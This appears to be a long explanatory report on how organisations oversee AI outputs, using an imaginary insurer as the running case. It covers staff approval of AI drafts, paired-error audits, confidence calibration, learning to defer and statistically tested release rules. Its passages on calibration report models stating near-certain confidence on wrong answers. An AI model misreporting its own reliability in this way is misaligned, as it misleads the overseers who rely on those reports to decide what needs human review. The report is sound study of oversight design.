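A legal duty to involve a person overrides the scores. The insurer may also want to give people some of the tasks that score as suitable for the AI. Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks easiest to delegate, which are frequent, procedural and easy to verify, are also the ones on which junior staff develop their judgement.

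### Staff approval of replies to students

BoilerTAI, a system built at Purdue University, drafts replies to questions that students post on a course's online forum. Software regularly looks for unanswered questions and sends them to GPT-4, along with instructions and course documents. Each draft appears on a dashboard, and students see it only after a teaching assistant approves it. The teaching assistant can post the draft, edit it or ask for another version, such as one with less detail or without code.

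Sinha, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tried BoilerTAI, a system that drafts replies for teaching assistants, for a semester in four computing courses of about 200 students each. One assistant in each course used it for all their replies. When asked how often they had to correct or significantly alter a draft, one assistant answered "sometimes", two "about half the time" and one "most of the time". All four still somewhat agreed that their replies had improved, and three somewhat agreed that they had become more efficient.

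These are the opinions of four people about a model that is now old. The researchers did not tell the students about the AI or survey them. They also gave no error rate for the posted replies, so the trial does not show how many mistakes the approval step caught. Under the insurer's rules, the assistants might have reviewed only selected replies, since a follow-up post can correct most wrong answers about programming. But those rules do not account for how often the model is wrong, because an organisation does not know that before testing. The trial does show why the assistants needed to review every draft, since they altered about half of them.

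In *Instructional Governance by Design*, Ethan Dickey (2026), one of BoilerTAI's developers, gives another reason to approve every reply. He argues that students often take what staff post on a forum as official guidance, so staff should remain accountable for it. He compares BoilerTAI with other teaching tools that need people at different points in the workflow. BoilerSketch draws diagrams of computing concepts, and assistants check them before use because a diagram can look authoritative but contain a subtle misconception. GLOW plays the part of a student so that teaching assistants can practise holding office hours. Nobody needs to approve each of its lines, because a poor one affects only a practice session. Program staff interpret the results and coach the trainees.

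One assistant told the researchers that the job used to involve working out the answer, phrasing it clearly and checking that it was correct, but was now mainly checking. This saves effort, but an assistant who no longer works out an answer before reading the draft has less to compare the draft with.

### Signing for architecture documents

Software architects write documents that explain how the parts of a system fit together and why they chose that design. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, describe a workflow at a large software organisation in which an AI agent drafts these documents from a shared repository. The agent is instructed to leave a visible marker wherever it lacks information for a section, instead of filling the gap with something plausible. An automated check then looks for leftover markers and for components that are not in the organisation's catalogue.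 This leaves reviewers free to judge whether the content is plausible and the reasons for the design are sound.

Two people must sign every draft. The architect responsible for the document checks its diagrams and reasoning, and the chief architect or system owner checks that it fits the wider system. The document names the AI agent as its source until an expert has reviewed it. When a practitioner signs, they take responsibility for the document and their name replaces the agent's, so readers can tell whether a person is accountable for it.

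Klatt and colleagues asked 13 architects and engineers to generate a document with an AI agent and review it, all within half an hour, then interviewed them. Eleven said using such a document without human review was unacceptable. Nine found or suspected at least one specific error, and in one case the agent had described the wrong component. The other four all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the document. Nine of the 13 also accepted their draft largely as it was, so at least five accepted a draft in which they had found or suspected an error, though they may have fixed the error first. Several blamed the time limit. One participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document properly would take at least a day.

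In a separate test, the agent's documents scored 100% for completeness and 93% for consistency. However, the scores came from a language model in the same family as the one that did most of the writing, and they did not measure whether the recorded design was right. One participant warned that people sometimes try to avoid reviewing a document because it looks professional. Another felt no ownership of a draft because they had "just clicked and asked the question".

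If the organisation makes that person sign, they become responsible for a document they barely know. To avoid this, Klatt and colleagues recommend setting aside time for review, assigning reviewers who know the subject, and concentrating on the passages where the agent had to infer something that was not in the repository. Their study covers one organisation, and Klatt worked there and built the tool, but the advice is easy to try. An insurer could have its software mark every sentence of a refusal that does not quote the policy or the claim form, and the assessor could start with those.

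The two signatures also cover different questions, which helps prevent each person from relying on the other. Gaube and colleagues tested their planning template on a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

### Why a second reader must fail on different cases

Adding a reviewer, or a model to check the reviewer, catches more errors only if one reader is right when the other is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes two hypothetical diagnostic models, each 90% accurate. One fails on exactly the cases that the hospital's doctors get wrong, while the other catches the doctors' mistakes. The hospital could not tell the models apart by accuracy alone.

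In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs were harder than others, and people working separately can make mistakes on the same hard input. Similarly, in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

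People and models may complement each other better than two models do. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors differed more from the doctors' errors than from each other's. An insurer that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. But even when a person and a model complement each other well, their judgements can lose their independence if one sees the other's answer. In a sample of 58 cases from a clinical trial, the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered after the doctor, but only 3% of the time when it answered first.

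### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. The audit works as follows:

1. Clinicians examine each case without the model and record their diagnosis and plan.
2. The evaluators run a locked version of the model, meaning one that nobody changes during the audit, on the same information.
3. They score both answers against a reference standard that they chose in advance.
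4. They sort every case into one of four cells: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

The number of cases where only the clinician was wrong shows how many errors the model might help catch. Cases where only the model was wrong are a danger, because a clinician who defers to it may abandon a correct answer. The double-fault rate is the share of cases where both are wrong, and if both also give the same wrong answer, nothing alerts the hospital to the error.

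In Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 (84.5%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 (8.0%) | 15 (1.5%) |

The clinician is wrong in 8.0% + 1.5% = 9.5% of cases and the model in 6.0% + 1.5% = 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven of the 1,000. The audit found 15, which is 2.1 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which excludes 0.71%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The clinician and the model tend to be wrong about the same patients.

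Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit before the audit, for example that the double-fault rate must not exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Under that limit, the hospital in the example would reject the model. That may be too strict, because the model was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician got wrong. With independent errors it would have been right in about 88, so the overlap meant about eight fewer possible corrections. The value of the 80 depends on how the hospital handles disagreements between the clinician and the model. Amoei and colleagues would send those cases to a second clinician working independently, since always trusting either side would lose the benefit of having both. In the example, the second clinician would review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a separate, tighter limit for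 cases where an error could cause serious harm, which seems more useful than a single ratio.

### How many cases the audit needs

Good pairings often fail the audit. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model whose errors really are independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. They say that if the confidence interval includes the limit, the audit is too small to decide, and the hospital must examine more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

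The numbers are so low because shared errors are rare. The limit of 1.2 times independence is 0.855%, or between eight and nine cases in 1,000. Independent readers would share about seven errors on average in 1,000 cases, but to pass, the whole confidence interval must be below the limit. That happens only if the audit finds two shared errors or fewer. With 20,000 cases, independent readers would share about 142 errors on average and would pass with up to roughly 145.

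Few organisations can examine 20,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 3,000 hours of expert time, and the vendor may well replace the model before the audit ends. A hospital with 1,000 cases can still detect a large overlap like the one in the example. It can also read the shared errors individually to see whether they involve the same condition or kind of patient and, if they do, avoid using the model for those patients. An inconclusive result would not show that the errors overlap.

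The framework is also conceptual, as Amoei and colleagues have not carried out the audit in a hospital. They know of no published example of the four-cell breakdown for clinicians working alone and a locked model on a site's own cases. The basic audit tests clinicians before they have seen the model's answers, so it cannot show how many correct answers they would abandon after seeing them. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians using the model. After adoption, clinicians would record their own judgement in every case before seeing the model's. This would keep their judgement independent but lose much of the time that a draft saves. The insurer could do this for 300 refusals a week, but not for thousands of small payments.

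The audit also needs cases with a reference answer. A hospital may have biopsy results or a later diagnosis. The insurer could ask a panel of senior assessors to decide old refusals again, but it would have no reference answer for most suspicions of fraud. The panel is also an imperfect reference, because its members had the same training as the assessors they are judging. If the assessors, the model and the panel all make the same mistake about an exclusion, the audit will count their answers as correct.

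## Setting the rule for which cases reach an expert

When the model sets the amount of a larger payment, the imaginary insurer wants its assessors to review selected drafts before release, but it still has to decide which ones. A common approach is to escalate a draft when the model's confidence is low. For instance, the insurer might release drafts with a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 without review and send the rest to an assessor.

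The insurer can get such a number in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities that a model computes for each fragment of text, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. The three can disagree. The computed probabilities are hard to use for a letter, because the same decision can be worded in many ways and each wording has its own probability. Customers of a closed model often can't see these probabilities, so the insurer will probably ask the model to state a number.

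### Calibration and confident errors

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough for a release rule. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would release all of its answers or none of them.

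The rule also needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. For a release rule, ranking seems more important, because the insurer can compensate for inflated scores by raising the threshold, but no threshold can separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

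A model can overestimate its chances of success and still rank problems better than chance by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry before it tried. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. These were forecasts about unsolved mathematics, and the model had picked the problems itself, so the results are weak evidence about its confidence in a finished insurance letter.

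A study of finance and insurance documents is closer to the insurer's problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions, three times each. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the "buried" condition it held many irrelevant ones too. The models had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The table applies a threshold of 90 to the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and escalates answers that came without a number:

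| Model and condition | Released | Wrong among released | Escalated | Wrong among escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 123 | 21 (17.1%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 5 | 4 |
| Fable 5, clean | 97 | 5 (5.2%) | 26 | 8 |
| Fable 5, buried | 81 | 9 (11.1%) | 41 | 18 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule would have caught none of the errors in the clean condition and four of 26 in the buried condition. Raising the threshold would not help much, because the model's average confidence in the top band was above 98. With Fable 5, the rule would have caught most of the errors, but the release error rate in the buried condition would still have been 11.1%.

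The true error rates are probably somewhat lower. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, found that his automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80, but the share fell to about 50% after provisional regrading. A rule that relies on stated confidence alone would still miss far too many errors.

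Models also differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and calculated each model's Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test. An insurer that switches to a newer or cheaper model should therefore test its old threshold on the new model before keeping it.

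### How training affects confidence

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then use methods such as fine-tuning and RLHF to make it follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this second stage. It used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.9% after the second stage, but the average calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.220, so the models' confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers to doubt.

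Part of the increase came from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The insurer could therefore have its software paste each draft into a new conversation, as if an employee had written it, and ask the model how likely the draft is to be right. This is easy to try, but the study covered fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so the insurer would need to test the method on its own drafts.

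Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also cause overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematical problems for every base model it evaluated, and finds that this training made the overconfidence worse. A likely reason is that a wrong answer earns nothing whether the model states 51% or 99% confidence, so the training does not discourage the higher number. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on small models, in which rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence and rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration.

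Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but customers can't easily tell whether a developer has done so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model releases and found no calibration results.

### Learning to defer

Even a perfect confidence score measures only the model's reliability, and the expert may struggle with the same cases. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) with learning to defer, a method in which a system learns from past cases when to pass a decision to a person.

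The simplest version compares expected losses. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of escalation as α for each error the expert makes, plus a fixed price β for consulting her. If a model's error costs 1, the system should escalate a case when:

α × (chance the expert is wrong) + β < (chance the model is wrong)

Suppose a wrong payment costs the insurer £400 on average, whoever makes the mistake, and a review costs £20. Then α is 1 and β is 20/400 = 0.05. On a claim for a damaged carpet, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the assessor 4%. Escalation costs 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 and release costs 0.10, so the assessor should see the claim. On a claim for an antique clock, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the assessor 28%. Escalation costs 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33 and release costs 0.30, so the draft should go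 out without review.

A threshold of 90 on a calibrated model would do the opposite, releasing the carpet claim and escalating the clock. But releasing the clock payment with a 30% chance of error is not a good result either. The formula compares only two options, and the insurer should probably choose a third, which is to pay for a valuation of the clock.

The system has to estimate these chances from data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use examples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides when to defer. One way to do this is to add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, because small changes to the model usually leave it unchanged. They therefore use a smooth substitute and prove that it is consistent,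 meaning roughly that minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

The model's uncertainty can still help such a system. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared learning to defer with and without information about uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. The version with uncertainty information sent 36% of patients to a doctor, compared with 69% for the other.

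Learning to defer works better for tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as diagnosis, than for tasks such as writing letters, where the output can be wrong in many ways. It also needs past cases for which the organisation knows both the expert's decision and the right answer. Customers of a closed model usually cannot train it jointly with the deferral rule, but they could train a separate program to decide which cases to escalate.

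### CoDoC

Google DeepMind took that separate approach with CoDoC, a medical imaging system it published with other researchers in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's reading and the eventual diagnosis. It doesn't need the image or access to the model's internals. From these records, it learns whether the model or clinicians have been more reliable in each range of scores. It then accepts the model's finding in the ranges where the model has been more reliable and sends the other cases to a clinician.

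On past breast-screening cases from Britain, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual practice of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. These results come from stored cases, so they do not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

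*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring in 2025. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

This approach depends on scores that vary with the difficulty of the case. If a language model gave nearly every draft a score of about 98, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, CoDoC could learn almost nothing from the scores.

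### Cho and Sun's method

Learning to defer aims to minimize average loss, which doesn't guarantee that the release error rate stays below a limit such as 5%. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) sets the limit first, then looks for the rule that releases the most work without exceeding it.

Their method applies to systems with two models. A generator drafts an answer, and a verifier gives it a score from 0 to 1 along with feedback. If the score is too low, the generator revises the draft and the verifier scores it again. A release rule consists of a threshold and a round limit. The system releases the first draft that reaches the threshold within the limit, and sends the case to an expert if none does. The organisation can treat both models as black boxes. It tests the rules as follows:

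1. It lists the candidate rules and chooses the error limit, the confidence level and the number of drafts that experts will check.
2. It runs the system on pilot cases, assigning each case one of the thresholds at random, until a draft passes or the rounds run out.
3. An expert judges each passing draft by the standard she applies to her own work. The organisation also records the cases in which nothing passed, because it needs them to estimate how much work each rule would automate.
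4. It stops when the experts have checked the planned number, whatever they found.
5. For each rule, it counts the checked drafts that the rule would have released, R, and the errors among them, B. It then calculates the probability that a rule with an error rate exactly at the limit would produce B errors or fewer in R drafts.
6. It approves a rule if this probability is small enough, after a correction for the number of rules.
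7. It adopts the approved rule that automates the most cases. If it has approved none, every case goes to an expert.

Step 5 uses an exact binomial test, the calculation that gives the chance of seeing a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses. One expert judgement can count towards several rules, because any rule with the same threshold and a limit of three or more rounds would release the same draft if it passes in round three. The judgement generally can't count towards a rule with another threshold, which might have released a different draft of the same letter.

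The correction is needed because testing more rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If the insurer ran ten independent tests, each on a rule with an error rate exactly at the limit and each with a 5% risk of approving the rule by luck, it would approve at least one about 40% of the time. Cho and Sun use a weighted Holm correction, which divides the permitted risk among the rules in advance and considers the rules with the strongest evidence first. Each time it approves a rule, it redistributes that rule's share of the risk among the remaining rules. It stops at the first rule that fails.

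The adopted rule is then guaranteed to keep to the limit with at least the chosen probability, even if the verifier's scores are uncalibrated or uninformative. The generator and verifier may well fail on the same cases, since Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. But the experts would see the resulting errors in the pilot, so the organisation would automate less.

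### Why a higher threshold can release more errors

Cho and Sun prove that a stricter threshold does not necessarily make releases safer. Their example can be restated with three claims. The generator writes up to three drafts for each claim, and the second draft is always wrong while the others are right. In round one, the verifier gives claim A a score of 0.33 and the others 0. In round two, A and B score 0.67 and C scores 0. In round three, all of them score 1.

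| Threshold | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Release error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Draft 1, right | Draft 2, wrong | Draft 3, right | 33% |
| 0.50 | Draft 2, wrong | Draft 2, wrong | Draft 3, right | 67% |
| 0.75 | Draft 3, right | Draft 3, right | Draft 3, right | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 makes the system reject a correct first draft of claim A and release an incorrect revision. Raising it again prevents this error. All three thresholds release every claim, so the insurer couldn't tell them apart by how much work they automate.

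Additional rounds can also lower or raise the error rate. On a set of difficult financial questions, Cho and Sun found that allowing a second round at a threshold of 0.90 raised the error rate from 13.46% to 14.44%. At a threshold of 1.00, the error rate was 6.25% after one round and 1.48% after ten, though the 6.25% comes from two errors in 32 answers.

### How many outputs experts must check

Suppose the insurer has chosen a rule in advance and wants 95% confidence that the rule's release error rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 drafts would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. This is below 5%, so 59 drafts without an error are enough. 58 would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.1%.

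If one error appears, the insurer needs 93 drafts. The chance of no errors is then 0.95⁹³ = 0.85%, and the chance of exactly one is 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 4.15%, which total just under 5%. If the insurer tests ten rules and splits the 5% risk equally among them, each rule must pass at 0.5%. That takes 104 error-free drafts per rule, because 0.95¹⁰⁴ = 0.48%. These figures follow from Cho and Sun's formula, with an equal split instead of their weighted correction.

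The insurer has to fix the number of checks beforehand. If it planned to check 59 drafts and continue to 93 if it found an error, a bad rule would have two chances to pass, and a rule with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time.

A good rule could also easily fail a test of only 59 drafts. If its true error rate is 1.2%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 drafts is 0.988⁵⁹, or about 49%. With 200 drafts, the insurer could allow up to four errors, and the same rule would pass about 91% of the time. At 20 minutes a draft, the larger test would take assessors about 67 hours.

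The number of checks needed rises steeply as a rule's true error rate approaches the limit. Cho and Sun show that it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two, and that no other method can improve on this. In one of their simulations with a 10% limit, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 checks to have a 90% chance of reaching its automation target, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300.

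### The financial question-answering study

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions from MultiHiertt, a benchmark about text and tables in company reports. A typical question asks for the growth in one kind of sales in the year when another kind was highest. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, generated the answers, and a stronger one, GPT-6 Luna, verified them. In the calibration pool, 53.60% of answers were correct after the first round and 88.65% after the tenth, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit.

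The researchers tested 30 rules, combining thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 with limits of one to ten rounds. They required 90% confidence rather than 95%, repeated the calibration 30 times with different pilot questions, and measured the results on 1,000 questions they had set aside. They also tried a simpler rule that releases an answer after three or five consecutive high scores, without any expert checks.

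| Method | Share automated | Release error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun, 1,000 checked answers | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 3,000 checked answers | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 5,000 checked answers | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | 1.30% | 0.00% |
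| Five scores of 1.00 in a row | 0.10% | 0.00% |

The averages in the first three rows hide an all-or-nothing pattern. With 1,000 checked answers, 27 of the 30 runs yielded no approved rule, so every question went to experts. The other three yielded a threshold of 1.00 with up to ten rounds, which automated 25% of the questions. With 5,000 checked answers, 29 runs yielded that same rule because the researchers had enough evidence to use the AI, even though it had not improved.

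The test needed so many checks partly because most of them were of answers at the two looser thresholds. Judging by the pass rates on the 1,000 test questions, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 checks would have been of answers that scored 1.00. An organisation that can choose one strict rule before the test would need far fewer checks. At a 25% pass rate, it could run the system on about 800 pilot cases and have experts check the 200 or so answers that pass. It would have to choose the rule using separate data, because picking the best-performing rule after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

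The rule requiring five scores of at least 0.95 automated three times as much work as Cho and Sun's method and missed the limit by less than one percentage point. An organisation that could tolerate 8% errors might well prefer this rule, and could check it on fresh cases with the same binomial test.

When questions are harder, the method can send all of them to experts. On a set of 1,676 difficult questions, it approved no rule in any of the 30 runs at a 5% limit, even with 800 checked answers. At a 10% limit, it approved a rule in 22 runs, and average automation was 10.63%.

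### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the pilot cases. If the insurer runs its pilot in summer, the result may not apply to the claims that follow a winter storm. Cho and Sun removed 377 questions whose answers they could not reliably determine, but a claims office cannot discard its unclear claims. The model will still write a draft when a policy clause is ambiguous, and the verifier may give that draft a high score.

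The experts' judgements must also be right. If assessors miss a third of the wrong payments, a rule with a measured error rate of 5% has a true rate of 7.5%. Cho and Sun started with the benchmark's answers and an automatic grader, then reviewed the results against the company reports with the help of an AI model. A researcher settled the ambiguous cases, and the study did not use a panel of financial experts. The review changed the grades of 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right, so the results depend heavily on its quality.

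The system must stay the same too, including the models, the instructions and the number of rounds, so the insurer would need to repeat the test after a vendor's update.

Finally, the limit applies to the average over all released cases. A rule could have a 1% error rate on carpet claims and 30% on subsidence claims and still pass if subsidence claims were rare. The insurer can test each type of claim separately, but each type then needs at least 59 checked drafts, and more if the insurer wants 95% confidence in all the types at once. For a type that arrives twice a month, collecting 59 drafts would take more than two years, so an assessor might as well review every claim of that type.

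## How well experts catch a model's errors, and what improves it

Sending a case to an expert prevents an error only if she recognises that the model's answer is wrong. Researchers usually test this by giving professionals some deliberately wrong advice and measuring how far their accuracy falls. Most participants have been doctors, so the imaginary insurer has to rely on evidence from medicine.

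### Wrong advice in controlled experiments

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in the journal NEJM AI, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model.

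The physicians given sound recommendations on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones on three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, the gap on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large, because both groups had sound recommendations on the other three.

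The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. It also had no group of untrained physicians. Training may have reduced the effect of bad advice somewhat, but it did not eliminate it.

In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their baseline accuracy without AI was 73.0%, but it fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

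An older study suggests that experience helps, but not enough. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

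| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In other settings, software has made the most skilled experts perform worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. When readers used the software, the share of cancers they found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the less discriminating readers but fell by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model won't worsen its senior assessors' judgement.

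The problem also arises with human advice. In another experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy. A second assessor who sees the first assessor's decision may therefore be as vulnerable as one who sees the model's draft.

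Ben Green's case against oversight mandates rests partly on experiments of this kind. In 2019, he and Yiling Chen found that people making predictions with an algorithm's help could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Their participants were online workers rather than domain experts, but *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar problem among clinicians. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not track whether the tool was right, which suggests that an assessor's confidence is weak evidence that she has caught the errors.

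### How 46 physicians used CORA

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians on real mistakes made by CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it has not found enough, and answers with links to the passages it used. The version in the experiment ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could install on its own computers.

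The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and most had at least four years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep their first choice. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

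Two rates give a better picture than the average:

- **Adoption of correct advice** is the share of cases in which the expert switches to the model's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right.
- **Resistance to wrong advice** is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong.

Someone who always follows the model has 100% adoption and 0% resistance, and someone who always ignores it has 0% adoption and 100% resistance. Chanda and colleagues found 64.3% adoption (110 of 171 decisions) and 64.6% resistance (31 of 48). The physicians could therefore tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, but they failed to adopt correct advice, or to resist incorrect advice, about a third of the time.

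The published counts also yield a table like the one in the paired-error audit:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of them (34%). In 17 they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in the other 44 they were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. If the physicians' initial errors had been independent of CORA's, there would have been about 27 shared errors (215 × 92 / 736) instead of 44.

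By the same counts, CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help. If the physicians had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had given it, they would have reached 94.0%. Most of the shortfall came from the 61 decisions in which they kept a wrong answer after CORA had given the right one. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA shared, so its advice cannot explain every change.

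The test favoured CORA somewhat. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, about 45% of the full set. They also told the physicians not to look anything up elsewhere, whereas a physician at work could open a textbook or examine the patient again. No group answered twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

### Citations and explanations

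Whether the physicians changed their minds depended heavily on whether a citation seemed to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

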